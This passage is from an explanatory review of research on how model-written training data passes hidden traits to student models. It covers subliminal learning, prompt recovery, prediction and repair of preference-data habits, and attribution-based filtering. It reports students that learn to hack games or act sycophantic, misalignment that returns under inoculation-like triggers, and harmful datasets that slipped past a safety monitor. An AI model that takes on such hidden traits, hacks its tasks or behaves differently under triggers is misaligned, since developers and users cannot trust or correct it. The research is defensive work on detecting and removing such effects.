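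After DPO on these pairs, the student's score for choosing cats in a multiple-choice question was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers swapped "chosen" and "rejected", the score was 7.9 points lower than the control's. This reversal is the best evidence that the labels transmit the preference, because both students trained on the same lists. After SFT on the chosen lists alone, the normal and swapped versions differed by only 1.2 points, compared with 13.3 after DPO. The results were weakest for pandas. In some cases the preference grew after a second round, in which the trained student wrote new lists for the judge.

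Magistrali and colleagues describe the label as a single bit of information per pair. Their judge had somewhat more influence than that, because it also chose which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst list from five, so its choice for each prompt could carry up to 4.3 bits. The judge also scored the lists by their exact log-probabilities, whereas a typical model judge reads two answers and writes a verdict. The researchers tested that more realistic kind of judge only in a preliminary way.

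### Is subliminal learning an artifact of small adapters?

Many of these experiments leave the student's original weights untouched and use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to each table of weights:

new weights = original weights + (α / r) × B × A

If the original table has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, then B has 4,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns. The number r is the *rank*, and α is a fixed scale. At rank 1, training adjusts 8,000 numbers for this table, and the correction can change the layer's output along only one direction. At rank 256, training adjusts about 2 million numbers, compared with all 16 million in full fine-tuning.

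Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles. It was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and absent with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the adapter settings.

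Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for all ranks, but with the usual scaling a low-rank adapter needs larger steps. When Feng and colleagues used the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest-rank adapters transferred the preference most strongly, and the effect fell steadily as rank increased. The table shows how often students of a teacher with a preference for cats named cats.

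| Student | Different number lists | Penalty on large weight changes | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 25,800 | None | 87% |
| Full fine-tuning | 25,800 | None | 3% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 10,000 | None | 62% |
| Rank-128 adapter | 10,000 | None | 0% |
| Rank-128 adapter | 10,000 | Yes | 78% |
| Rank-256 adapter | 10,000 | Yes | 79% |

The last two rows show that students can acquire the preference without a low-rank adapter. Students with a high-rank adapter did so when training penalized large changes to the adapter's weights. With 500,000 different lists, students with adapters of every rank named cats often, as did students with full fine-tuning. At high ranks, repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times had much less effect than training twice on 25,800 lists.

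Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions favor simple solutions. A model with many free weights and few examples can memorize the lists. Each new list adds to what the model must memorize, whereas a small general change that imitates the effect of "You love cats" helps it fit all of them. A low rank or a penalty makes memorizing harder even when there are few lists. This is similar to the explanation for why narrow bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned, in which the general rule is also easier to learn than the narrow one.

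The same pattern appeared in preference training. Students trained on pairs from logit-linear selection barely picked up the preference for owls when DPO's β was 0.02. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer at every adapter size, even though a larger β keeps the student closer to its reference policy.

The KL penalty that kept emergent misalignment narrow applied to the model's answers on other subjects, whereas the penalties that strengthened the preference for cats limited the total size of the weight changes. A preference for cats requires only a small change. A KL penalty on ordinary questions about animals would probably suppress the preference, but developers would first have to suspect that animals were the problem.

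Feng and colleagues have refuted the claim that subliminal learning needs a low-rank adapter. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect mostly disappeared when they trained students with one system prompt and tested them with another. A student trained under Qwen's default prompt, which names Qwen as the assistant, chose wolves up to 50% of the time under the same prompt but only about 13% of the time with no system prompt. Switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Feng and colleagues always tested their students under the system prompt used in training, so they did not check whether the effect survives a change of prompt.

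Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherent text, so their results show how strong transfer can be more than how strong it typically is. Developers usually choose the rate at which the trained model best predicts examples held back from training. When Feng and colleagues did that, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

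The effect of rank is less clear for preference pairs. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post by the same team, found that transfer from selected pairs grew with rank, the opposite of the trend for number lists. In their later paper, low-rank adapters transferred the preference more strongly than full fine-tuning, and the differences among ranks were small.

### Recovering the trait from the data

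Reading the examples doesn't help. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not name the animal when they inspected the number lists. Hu and colleagues use the model in a different way, by searching for the system prompt that best explains the data. For lists written under some unknown prompt, the average training loss with a candidate prompt is

loss = constant + KL divergence (probabilities under the true prompt ‖ probabilities under the candidate)

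With enough data and a perfect search, the prompt with the lowest loss would therefore be the one the teacher received. There are too many possible prompts to search them all, so the SALVE method looks for an approximate answer.

SALVE replaces the system prompt with 128 lists of numbers, which need not correspond to any words, and adjusts them until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model puts the numbers into words. The first attempt is often generic or garbled, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best texts so far, measures how well the model predicts 256 training examples given each version, and keeps the best four.

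Hu and colleagues tested this on number lists from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs, compared with 7 for an earlier method it builds on and none for seven other prompt-search methods. The average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the true prompts, so SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap between the default and true prompts.

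SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that barely changed Llama students after the usual training, so the preference was present in the data. Hu and colleagues then added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, or trained only the numbers that represent each token at the model's input. Either change made Llama students acquire the preference. A dataset that seems harmless with one training method can therefore have an effect with another.

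The method was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher with a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected a more generic one that predicted the data better. A steering vector can change a model in ways that no short text describes, so the text that best predicts the data may not mention the animal.

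Results for selected preference pairs were mixed. One language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how a model's behavior might have changed, and another judged whether any guess matched the hidden trait. For almost all students, at least one of three runs produced a clearly matching prompt, while random pairs scored near zero. But some runs failed completely. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data only called for a friendly, playful tone, and another included an instruction to compliment people along with an irrelevant remark about carbs. An auditor who didn't know the hidden trait would have trouble deciding which parts to take seriously.

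All the datasets in these tests had a hidden effect by design. A single prompt can describe only a dataset's most prominent effect, which in ordinary post-training data would probably be the intended one, such as being helpful or following a format. For the number lists, Hu and colleagues also searched with the same model that had written them. A developer who gets data from elsewhere may not know which model wrote it.

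Amjith and colleagues examine the trained student instead. They compare the changes in its adapter with directions that represent particular words. This comparison identified the trait of nearly every student. It doesn't require the training data, but it finds the problem only after training.

### From favorite animals to production training

Researchers use animal preferences because they can measure the result with a question answered in one word. A preference for owls is a very simple trait, but more complex traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on unrelated data learned to count letters with up to 59.8% accuracy, while the best steering vector the researchers could find raised the model's accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%. In another test, students trained only on numbers written by a teacher that hacked games tried to hack in 58.3% of their own games. Students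 also picked up a conditional habit of answering in French when a question contains a woman's name. Feng and colleagues could reproduce the transfer of this habit with small adapters but not with full fine-tuning.

Some conditions in production make hidden transfer more likely than in these experiments. Developers often train a model on text from its close relatives, so teacher and student may well share a base model. Developers also have far more data, and more data helped even full fine-tuning transfer a preference. The effect also extends beyond small open models. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose exact training method is not public.

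Other conditions weaken the transfer. In the experiments, every example comes from a teacher with the same strong bias. The students' preference weakened as Hu and colleagues replaced more of the lists with unrelated numbers. Production data mixes many sources and tasks, and production models run under many different system prompts, which weakened the effect in Nief and colleagues' tests. The experiments therefore show that quirks can pass through model-written examples, but their percentages can't be used as estimates for a commercial model. Hu and colleagues point to early reports of similar effects in data that wasn't built to produce them, including the study of sycophancy and the Qwen pairs behind Olmo 3.

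The demonstrations contained the word "goblin", so imitation can explain the habit without subliminal learning. Subliminal learning matters more for the repair. OpenAI filtered out data with creature words, but a model with the habit also writes answers that mention no creatures, and these could still pass a weak preference for goblins to a successor built on the same base model. To guard against that, developers could have a model without the habit rewrite the examples, or train a small student model on the filtered data and count how often it mentions goblins.

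## Can one tell before training what a preference dataset will teach?

OpenAI traced the goblins to their source only after several models had picked up the habit. Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire try to predict such habits from the preference data before a model is trained on it. They tested their method mainly on Dolci, a set of roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3.

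They start with the model they are about to train, which in most experiments is Llama-3.1-8B after SFT. The model processes both answers in every pair, and a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features shows which concepts are active in each. Earlier work by Movva and colleagues used 32 features of text embeddings instead, and did not train a language model on the pairs to see whether it picked up the preferences they found.

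Single features can be too narrow to be useful. For example, one might respond to bold type in web text and another to bold type in scientific documents. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features that tend to be active together. They then search the dataset in two ways, starting from either the answers or the prompts.

### Starting from the answers

The *feature-conditioned* procedure looks for parts of the dataset where the chosen answers show a concept unusually often or unusually rarely. It has four steps:

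1. For each pair, the researchers record how often each of 814 feature groups is active in the two answers combined. They use these records to sort the pairs into 512 clusters with similar content, typically of about 400 pairs.
2. They score each pair on each feature group. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the group's features.
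3. For each cluster and feature group, they calculate the average score inside the cluster minus the average score in the rest of the dataset.
4. They repeat the calculation on two halves of the data, keep the results that have the same sign in both, and rank them by the smaller of the two differences.

The researchers first cluster the pairs without considering which answer was chosen. If they had clustered them by the difference between chosen and rejected answers, finding such a difference within a cluster would prove nothing, because the pairs would have been grouped by it.

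The third step compares each cluster with the rest of the dataset because many features are more active in chosen answers throughout the dataset. Chosen answers may be longer, for example, and so activate more features. Suppose a feature group for friendly closing phrases scores 0.10 on average across the dataset, 0.10 in pairs about cooking and 0.25 in pairs about medication. Both clusters score above zero, so without this comparison both would seem to reward friendly closings. Subtracting the score for the rest of the dataset leaves about 0 for cooking and about 0.15 for medication, so only medication stands out.

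Subtracting the overall averages hides preferences that the whole dataset shares, and the model learns those too. If every part of the dataset rewarded friendly closings equally, no cluster would stand out, but the model would still learn to write friendly closings. Developers therefore need to look at the overall averages as well.

The 512 clusters and 814 feature groups give about 417,000 combinations, so some large differences will arise by chance. Checking that a difference has the same sign in both halves is weak protection by itself, because a difference due to noise will pass half the time. Ranking by the smaller of the two differences helps more, because noise rarely produces a large difference in both halves.

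### Starting from the prompts

If chosen answers contain more refusals overall, developers can't tell whether that is good or bad, because they want the model to refuse requests for weapons but not for ordinary advice. The *prompt-conditioned* procedure separates these cases.

The researchers group features that are active on similar prompts, and separately group answer features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each prompt group, they select the pairs whose prompts express it most strongly, and test whether the chosen answers in those pairs lean toward a group of answer features more than in the rest of the dataset. They might find, for example, that chosen answers to speculative physics questions praise the user more than chosen answers usually do.

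A language model describes each group from a sample of its contents, and people browse the top results. The descriptions don't affect the calculations, but a misleading one could cause someone to overlook a problem.

### What the predictions got right

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after training, and measured how much the activity of each feature group had changed. The feature-conditioned predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different features changed (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-conditioned predictions accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58). The prompt-conditioned result is lower, probably because many prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the dataset, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

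The R² of 0.9 is good, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and the test prompts came from that same dataset. It therefore doesn't show whether the method can predict behavior in unfamiliar situations, such as the broad misalignment that can follow from training on narrow bad advice. The same autoencoder also produced both the predictions and the measurements, so a trait it has no feature for would be missing from both without lowering R².

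R² is also a poor measure of the size of the changes. If every feature changed by exactly half the predicted amount, a line fitted through the points would still have an R² of 1.

DPO trains a model to write answers more like the chosen ones, so features that are common in chosen answers should become more common. A simpler method, such as counting words and formatting marks, might predict much of the same change. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that the company's approach has an important advantage over having a language model read the dataset. Neither the announcement nor the paper compares the two on the same data.

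### What Dolci taught

The feature-conditioned search found many pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire reports that these requests often used a fictional setting as an excuse, for example by asking the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. After DPO, the rate of harmful responses was 1 to 12 percentage points higher in all four models tested. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on Tulu 3's preference data instead of Dolci.

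DPO also raised the models' compliance with harmless requests in one benchmark from 88–90% to 98–100%. The pairs seem to have taught the models to comply more with requests in general, including harmful ones.

The prompt-conditioned search found narrower habits. In one example, users had asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers were detailed stories, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. Bhalla and colleagues tested four of these habits with 100 prompts each. The last column of the table shows the best result from the repairs they tried.

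| Behavior of Llama-3.1-8B | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links on sensitive topics, total | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users who ask nonsensical physics questions, scale of 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Recognizes a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Content typical of the fan fiction, scale of 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

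The links are a clear example of a confound. Chosen answers to requests for resources often included links, which look helpful whether or not they work. The model learned to add links, but it had no way to look up real ones.

These results are the best argument for searching the data before training. Few developers would write a test for fan fiction about dead fish, and a general sycophancy test suite showed almost no change after DPO even though the model praised physics questions more. But the researchers picked these examples because they were striking, and don't report how many of the top predictions were wrong, so developers can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

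### Explaining away a trait

Once developers know about an unwanted trait, they can try to keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues describe several fixes as ways of *explaining away* the trait. Suppose answers were chosen partly because they contain more bold type. If something other than the model's weights accounts for the bold type during training, the weights don't have to change to produce it.

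*Reward shaping* shows this most directly. In DPO, it adds a term to the loss for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(β × (model's margin − reference policy's margin) + λ × (trait in chosen − trait in rejected))

A detector, such as a steering vector or a feature of the autoencoder, measures the amount of the trait in each answer. Without the extra term, every pair starts with a weight of one half. If the chosen answer has much more bold type and the extra term is 2, the weight drops to σ(−2), or 0.12. If the rejected answer has more bold type and the term is −2, the weight rises to 0.88. Pairs that favor less bold type then influence training about seven times as much as pairs that favor more. A large enough λ can train the model to avoid bold type, and a negative λ strengthens the trait.

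The other repairs act on the data, the activations or the prompt:

- *Filtering* removes pairs in which the trait seems to explain the preference, or ignores individual tokens that express it.
- *Steering during training* adds a steering vector for the trait to the activations while the model trains. The vector already makes answers with the trait more probable, so the weights have less to learn. Developers remove the vector afterward.
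- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait, such as "Use bold formatting heavily." The model can then treat the bold type as a response to the instruction. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Inoculation prompting probably works for the same reason that training on insecure code did not make models broadly misaligned when the prompts said the code was for education.

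### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the repairs on traits they had added themselves. For one trait, they rewrote about 5% of the demonstrations to mention goblins and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned them. They had to change the demonstrations too because DPO can hardly strengthen a trait that the reference policy almost never shows. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to test questions. The researchers added four other traits in the same way: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict.

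The repairs greatly reduced most of the traits. Ignoring individual tokens was less reliable for traits such as formality, which affect a whole answer.

This experiment tests the repairs better than it tests detection. The researchers knew about the goblins and built a detector from separate examples written to show them. Goodfire says its pipeline also identified the goblins, but the paper does not describe a search by someone who didn't know what to look for. The goblins would also have been easier to find than most real problems because there were 13,680 goblin pairs, about 50 times as many pairs as in a typical prompt group.

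### How the repairs did on real traits

Formatting was the easiest real trait to measure, since a program can count bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. Reward shaping and ignoring tokens worked best overall, and often brought formatting back to about its level before DPO with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But when the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, the others usually became rarer too, perhaps because a detector trained to recognize bold type partly responds to any heavily formatted text.

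Detectors based on the autoencoder's features had fewer side effects but reduced formatting less. The autoencoder may have several features for bold type, each for a different context, so acting on one does not affect the others. Developers would have to find them all to remove bold type completely, and might then affect other formatting again.

The safety repairs had larger effects. For each model, the table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that were themselves harmful, then the percentage of harmless requests the model complied with.

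| Model | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 89 | 21.7 / 99 | 15.6 / 96 | 4.0 / 84 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 90 | 13.2 / 98 | 5.8 / 93 | 1.4 / 80 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 98 | 3.4 / 96 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88 | 19.7 / 98 | 5.0 / 94 | 0.3 / 86 |

Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful responses and kept accuracy on other tasks within about one point of ordinary DPO. But it made three of the four models refuse between 14% and 20% of the harmless requests, more than they refused before DPO. Filtering, which dropped the 5% of pairs that most favored compliance over refusal, left somewhat more harmful responses but far fewer unnecessary refusals, so some developers might reasonably prefer it. The researchers report results for the best setting they tried for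 each method, which probably makes every method look slightly better than it would on new tests.

Steering during training worked less well at first. The researchers steered the model away from refusal while it trained on chosen answers, so that it would learn to refuse more to compensate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, harmful responses fell only from 19.7% to 17.9%. The refusal vector also became less effective at steering the trained models, so they may have adapted to the vector instead of learning to refuse. Steering while the model trained on the rejected answers, many of which were refusals, reduced harmful responses to 8.8% and hardly affected responses to harmless requests.

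The repairs mostly failed on the narrow habits that the prompt-conditioned search found. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented 354 of them. The researchers had removed all 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links matching a search pattern, so the model must have learned much of the habit from something else. Removing the fan fiction pairs didn't help. The SFT demonstrations contained a much larger collection of the same stories, and DPO may have strengthened what the model learned from them by rewarding other creative writing.

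Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the dataset contained too little separate evidence about these habits. If sycophancy appears almost only in physics answers, for example, a detector can't easily distinguish it from physics. They were able to strengthen a poetic style in creative writing by applying reward shaping to 6,400 pairs, or 2.4% of the dataset, without reducing general ability by more than about a point. This shows that reward shaping can affect one kind of prompt without changing the rest. The result is weaker evidence that it can remove unwanted habits, because they were adding a style and had many more examples than the fan fiction search had found.

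### When an inoculated trait comes back

Inoculation prompting worked on the planted traits but did not consistently improve safety, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of the safety results. A more general weakness is that a model that learns to show a trait only when an instruction asks for it may show the trait again when someone gives a similar instruction.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested an inoculation prompt with training data that led models to identify as Hitler. The prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so in 90% of cases with the inoculation prompt, and at high rates with close paraphrases of it. Without a system prompt, 2% of the inoculated models' answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models trained without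 inoculation, but their share rose to 13% under some other prompts.

In a version with a different inoculation prompt, misalignment increased when the system prompt told the model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Developers can't anticipate every such trigger by reading prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behavior when it produces activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted the strength of the effect better than similarity between the texts, so developers could use it to choose which prompts to test.

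### Outside tests and other ways to predict

Goodfire includes these methods in Silico, a platform for designing models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Ai2 (2026), the nonprofit institute that made Dolci and Olmo 3, accepts the finding about harmful requests in its published account of the work. Ai2 explains that Goodfire could trace the problem because the data, the training recipe and the intermediate models are public. The account describes Goodfire's experiments but does not report repeating them.

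Another group of researchers also found that Olmo 3 became safer during SFT and less safe during DPO. They ranked the values the model expressed in its answers at each stage and tried to predict the changes from the training data. For preference data, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answers from those for the chosen ones and measured how well the difference aligned with a direction for each value. The predictions were usually better than chance, but many of the values changed along with the model's general tendency to refuse. The researchers called their results somewhat inconclusive.

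In one of their failures, they trained an Olmo model on pairs about harmlessness in which the chosen answers were generally safer than the rejected ones. The model became less safe, probably because even the chosen answers were less safe than its own. Any method that compares only chosen and rejected answers would fail to predict this, so developers should also compare the chosen answers with what the model already writes.

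In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied demonstrations instead of preference pairs. They averaged a model's activations over the training examples, added the average to the untrained model's activations, and asked it questions such as which animal it liked best. Their datasets contained hidden biases that people and language models could not find by reading. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the favored item.

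| Hidden bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases, but greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted an increase for New York, where the rate actually collapsed. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, but a developer who hadn't trained the model yet would not know which strength was best. The developer would also have to know which question to ask, while the searches of Dolci found habits that nobody had named beforehand.

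Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), who also studied demonstrations, ran a broader test in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. The questions covered 17 models and 32 datasets, and the final test used only models and datasets that had not been used to build the forecaster. This is harder than a test based on a single training run, and it counts false alarms as well as successes.

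Leading language models did about as well as guessing when asked directly whether a dataset would increase a given failure. On a test balanced between cases where the failure increased and cases where it didn't, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Chen and colleagues then had a language model investigate each dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behavior. A simple formula that combined these ratings with how common each failure was in other training runs and how often the model already showed it was right 69.7% of the time. The formula relied almost entirely on how strongly the dataset pushed toward its most prominent failure, even when the question was about a different one, so it may be better at recognizing harmful datasets than at predicting exactly what they will do.

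Data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Chen and colleagues built their harmful datasets from examples that a safety monitor had missed, and training on them caused broad misbehavior. Their ratings helped a classifier find some harmful examples that OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data missed. When they removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, the trained models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations they were hardly better than models trained on all the data.

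## Can the responsible examples be found and removed?

When a trained model has an unwanted behavior, developers can try to find the examples that caused it, delete them and retrain. *Data attribution* means estimating which training examples caused a behavior. The most reliable method is to leave out one example at a time, retrain the model and measure the difference, but a dataset of 378,000 preference pairs would need 378,000 training runs. Researchers therefore compute a score that takes less computation for every example, delete the highest-scoring examples together, and retrain once to see whether the behavior becomes less common.

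Searching for matching text won't find the examples responsible for most habits. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes tools that scan trillions of tokens for exact or near-exact matches with a model's output. These tools find memorized passages, but an example can encourage flattery without sharing a sentence with the flattering answer.

### How the scores work

An *influence function* estimates how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more:

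influence = −(gradient of the behavior) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the example's loss)

A gradient lists how much a quantity changes when each weight increases a little. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, hence the minus sign, and the product shows whether that movement strengthens the behavior. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the loss on the other examples would rise steeply. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers either approximate it with a method called EK-FAC or omit H and compare the directions of the two gradients.

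The behavior also has to be expressed as a number with a gradient. For emergent misalignment, Paulo and colleagues weighted the gradient for each sampled answer by how far its grade was above or below the average for the same question. Features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English, then tend to cancel out, as they do in a steering vector.

A *probe* is a direction in the activations that separates texts with a trait from texts without it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two ways of scoring an example with such a direction v, for instance a persona vector:

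vector filter = v · (activations for the training answer)

projection difference = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

The second formula comes from earlier work on persona vectors. It subtracts the model's own answer because training the model on an answer it would have written anyway changes little. For preference pairs, researchers can subtract the rejected answer instead. Kowal and colleagues show that an influence function for v reduces roughly to the projection difference if we leave out H and ignore how the weights affect each text's activations.

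The third method has a language model read each example and rate how strongly it shows or encourages the behavior. This doesn't require access to the trained model's weights. However, the rating is based only on the text, and an example's effect also depends on the model being trained.

Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to estimate H.

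### A harmful habit in Olmo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied an unintended behavior in Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the original request but complied 95% of the time when the request set a 50-word limit. Other instructions about length, tone or format had similar effects on other harmful requests.

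They traced the habit in three steps:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which the model complied only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction.
2. For each of these, they ran the new harmful answer and the old refusal through the SFT model and subtracted the activations. The average difference was their probe.
3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe.

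The highest-ranked pairs contained harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data, repeated DPO, and tested the new models on 120 real user requests of the same form.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
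| Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs worked less well when a judge or gradients ranked them than when the probe did, although both beat the probe at the smallest number of removals. Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes building the probe, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated and graded about 3.2 million answers. Swapping labels slightly lowered scores on school mathematics, and both filtering and swapping made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests.

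The 84% comes from a much larger deletion. Twenty models had written the answers, and if each had contributed equally, removing every pair with an answer from any four of them would delete 37% of the data. Different ways of ranking the source models also gave different sets of four, so the result doesn't show that these four were responsible.

### Some bad examples matter more than others

An ordinary influence function starts from a particular answer, so it can pick out examples that share the answer's incidental content. Kowal and colleagues' method, *Concept Influence*, starts from a direction for the trait instead. In one test, a model had given violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions picked out training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out text about slavery, conspiracy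 theories and crime.

The team tested the rankings on four datasets that were half harmless and half harmful. Deleting the highest-scoring examples made the trained models much less malicious, and Concept Influence worked best. The vector filter did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were faulty solutions to math problems.

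The vector filter, which takes little compute, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2–3% of them toxic. Training on everything raised a score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and a score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest also reached 67, with a malice score of 0.8. Chat models may need few examples to learn to follow instructions, which would explain much of why 5% of the data was enough. Filtering lowered the malice score by 1.5 points compared with training on everything, but malice was already rare.

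Paulo and colleagues tested whether some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others. They used several filters to choose which 20% of their bad career advice to delete, and retrained Olmo 3 twelve times for each filter. Deleting a random 20% left the misalignment rate at about 45%. Deleting the most influential examples lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential raised it to almost 55%. Filtering by a harmfulness classifier's ratings had much less effect.

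The differences were larger when the models trained on only a tenth of the data. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Some of this reflects how well the models learned the task itself, since training on the least influential 20% also reduced the rate of bad career advice, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

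The influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits only partly explained the ranking, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. Rankings also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. A ranking computed on one model is therefore less reliable for filtering another model's data.

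Influence scores clearly contain information about which examples matter, yet the best filter that removed 20% of the examples reduced misalignment by only about a ninth. A random 5% of the examples had been enough to produce the full effect, so the 80% that remained was far more than necessary.

### Ordinary habits are much harder to filter

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee applied these methods to habits a chatbot picks up during normal training. They first checked that the methods could work at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, training a model on the mixture, deleting the 6,000 highest-ranked examples, and retraining.

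| Examples deleted | Risky examples among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Ranked by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Ranked by activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Ranked by a probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Ranked by a judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| All the risky ones | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found almost all of the risky examples, as expected, since risky financial advice is easy to recognize. The activation method left more risky examples in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model was only half as misaligned. This supports the finding that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, though it also means EK-FAC missed the ones that mattered here.

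Rosser and Lee then turned to Olmo 3. They started from a version that had finished pretraining and a later stage called *mid-training*, and trained it on about 25,000 of the SFT examples. They chose seven behaviors that became more common:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
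- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, the researchers ranked the examples with all four methods, deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and asked it 100 test questions. Except for refusal, deleting the top-ranked examples was generally no better than deleting the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings", yet deleting 10% of the data, 50 times as many examples, did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Deleting the examples ranked highest by one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every other behavior.

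The researchers removed every bold marker from the training data, which didn't require a ranking, and the share of answers with bold type stayed the same. This surprising result needs replication, because how often the starting model uses bold type may depend on how the question is formatted.

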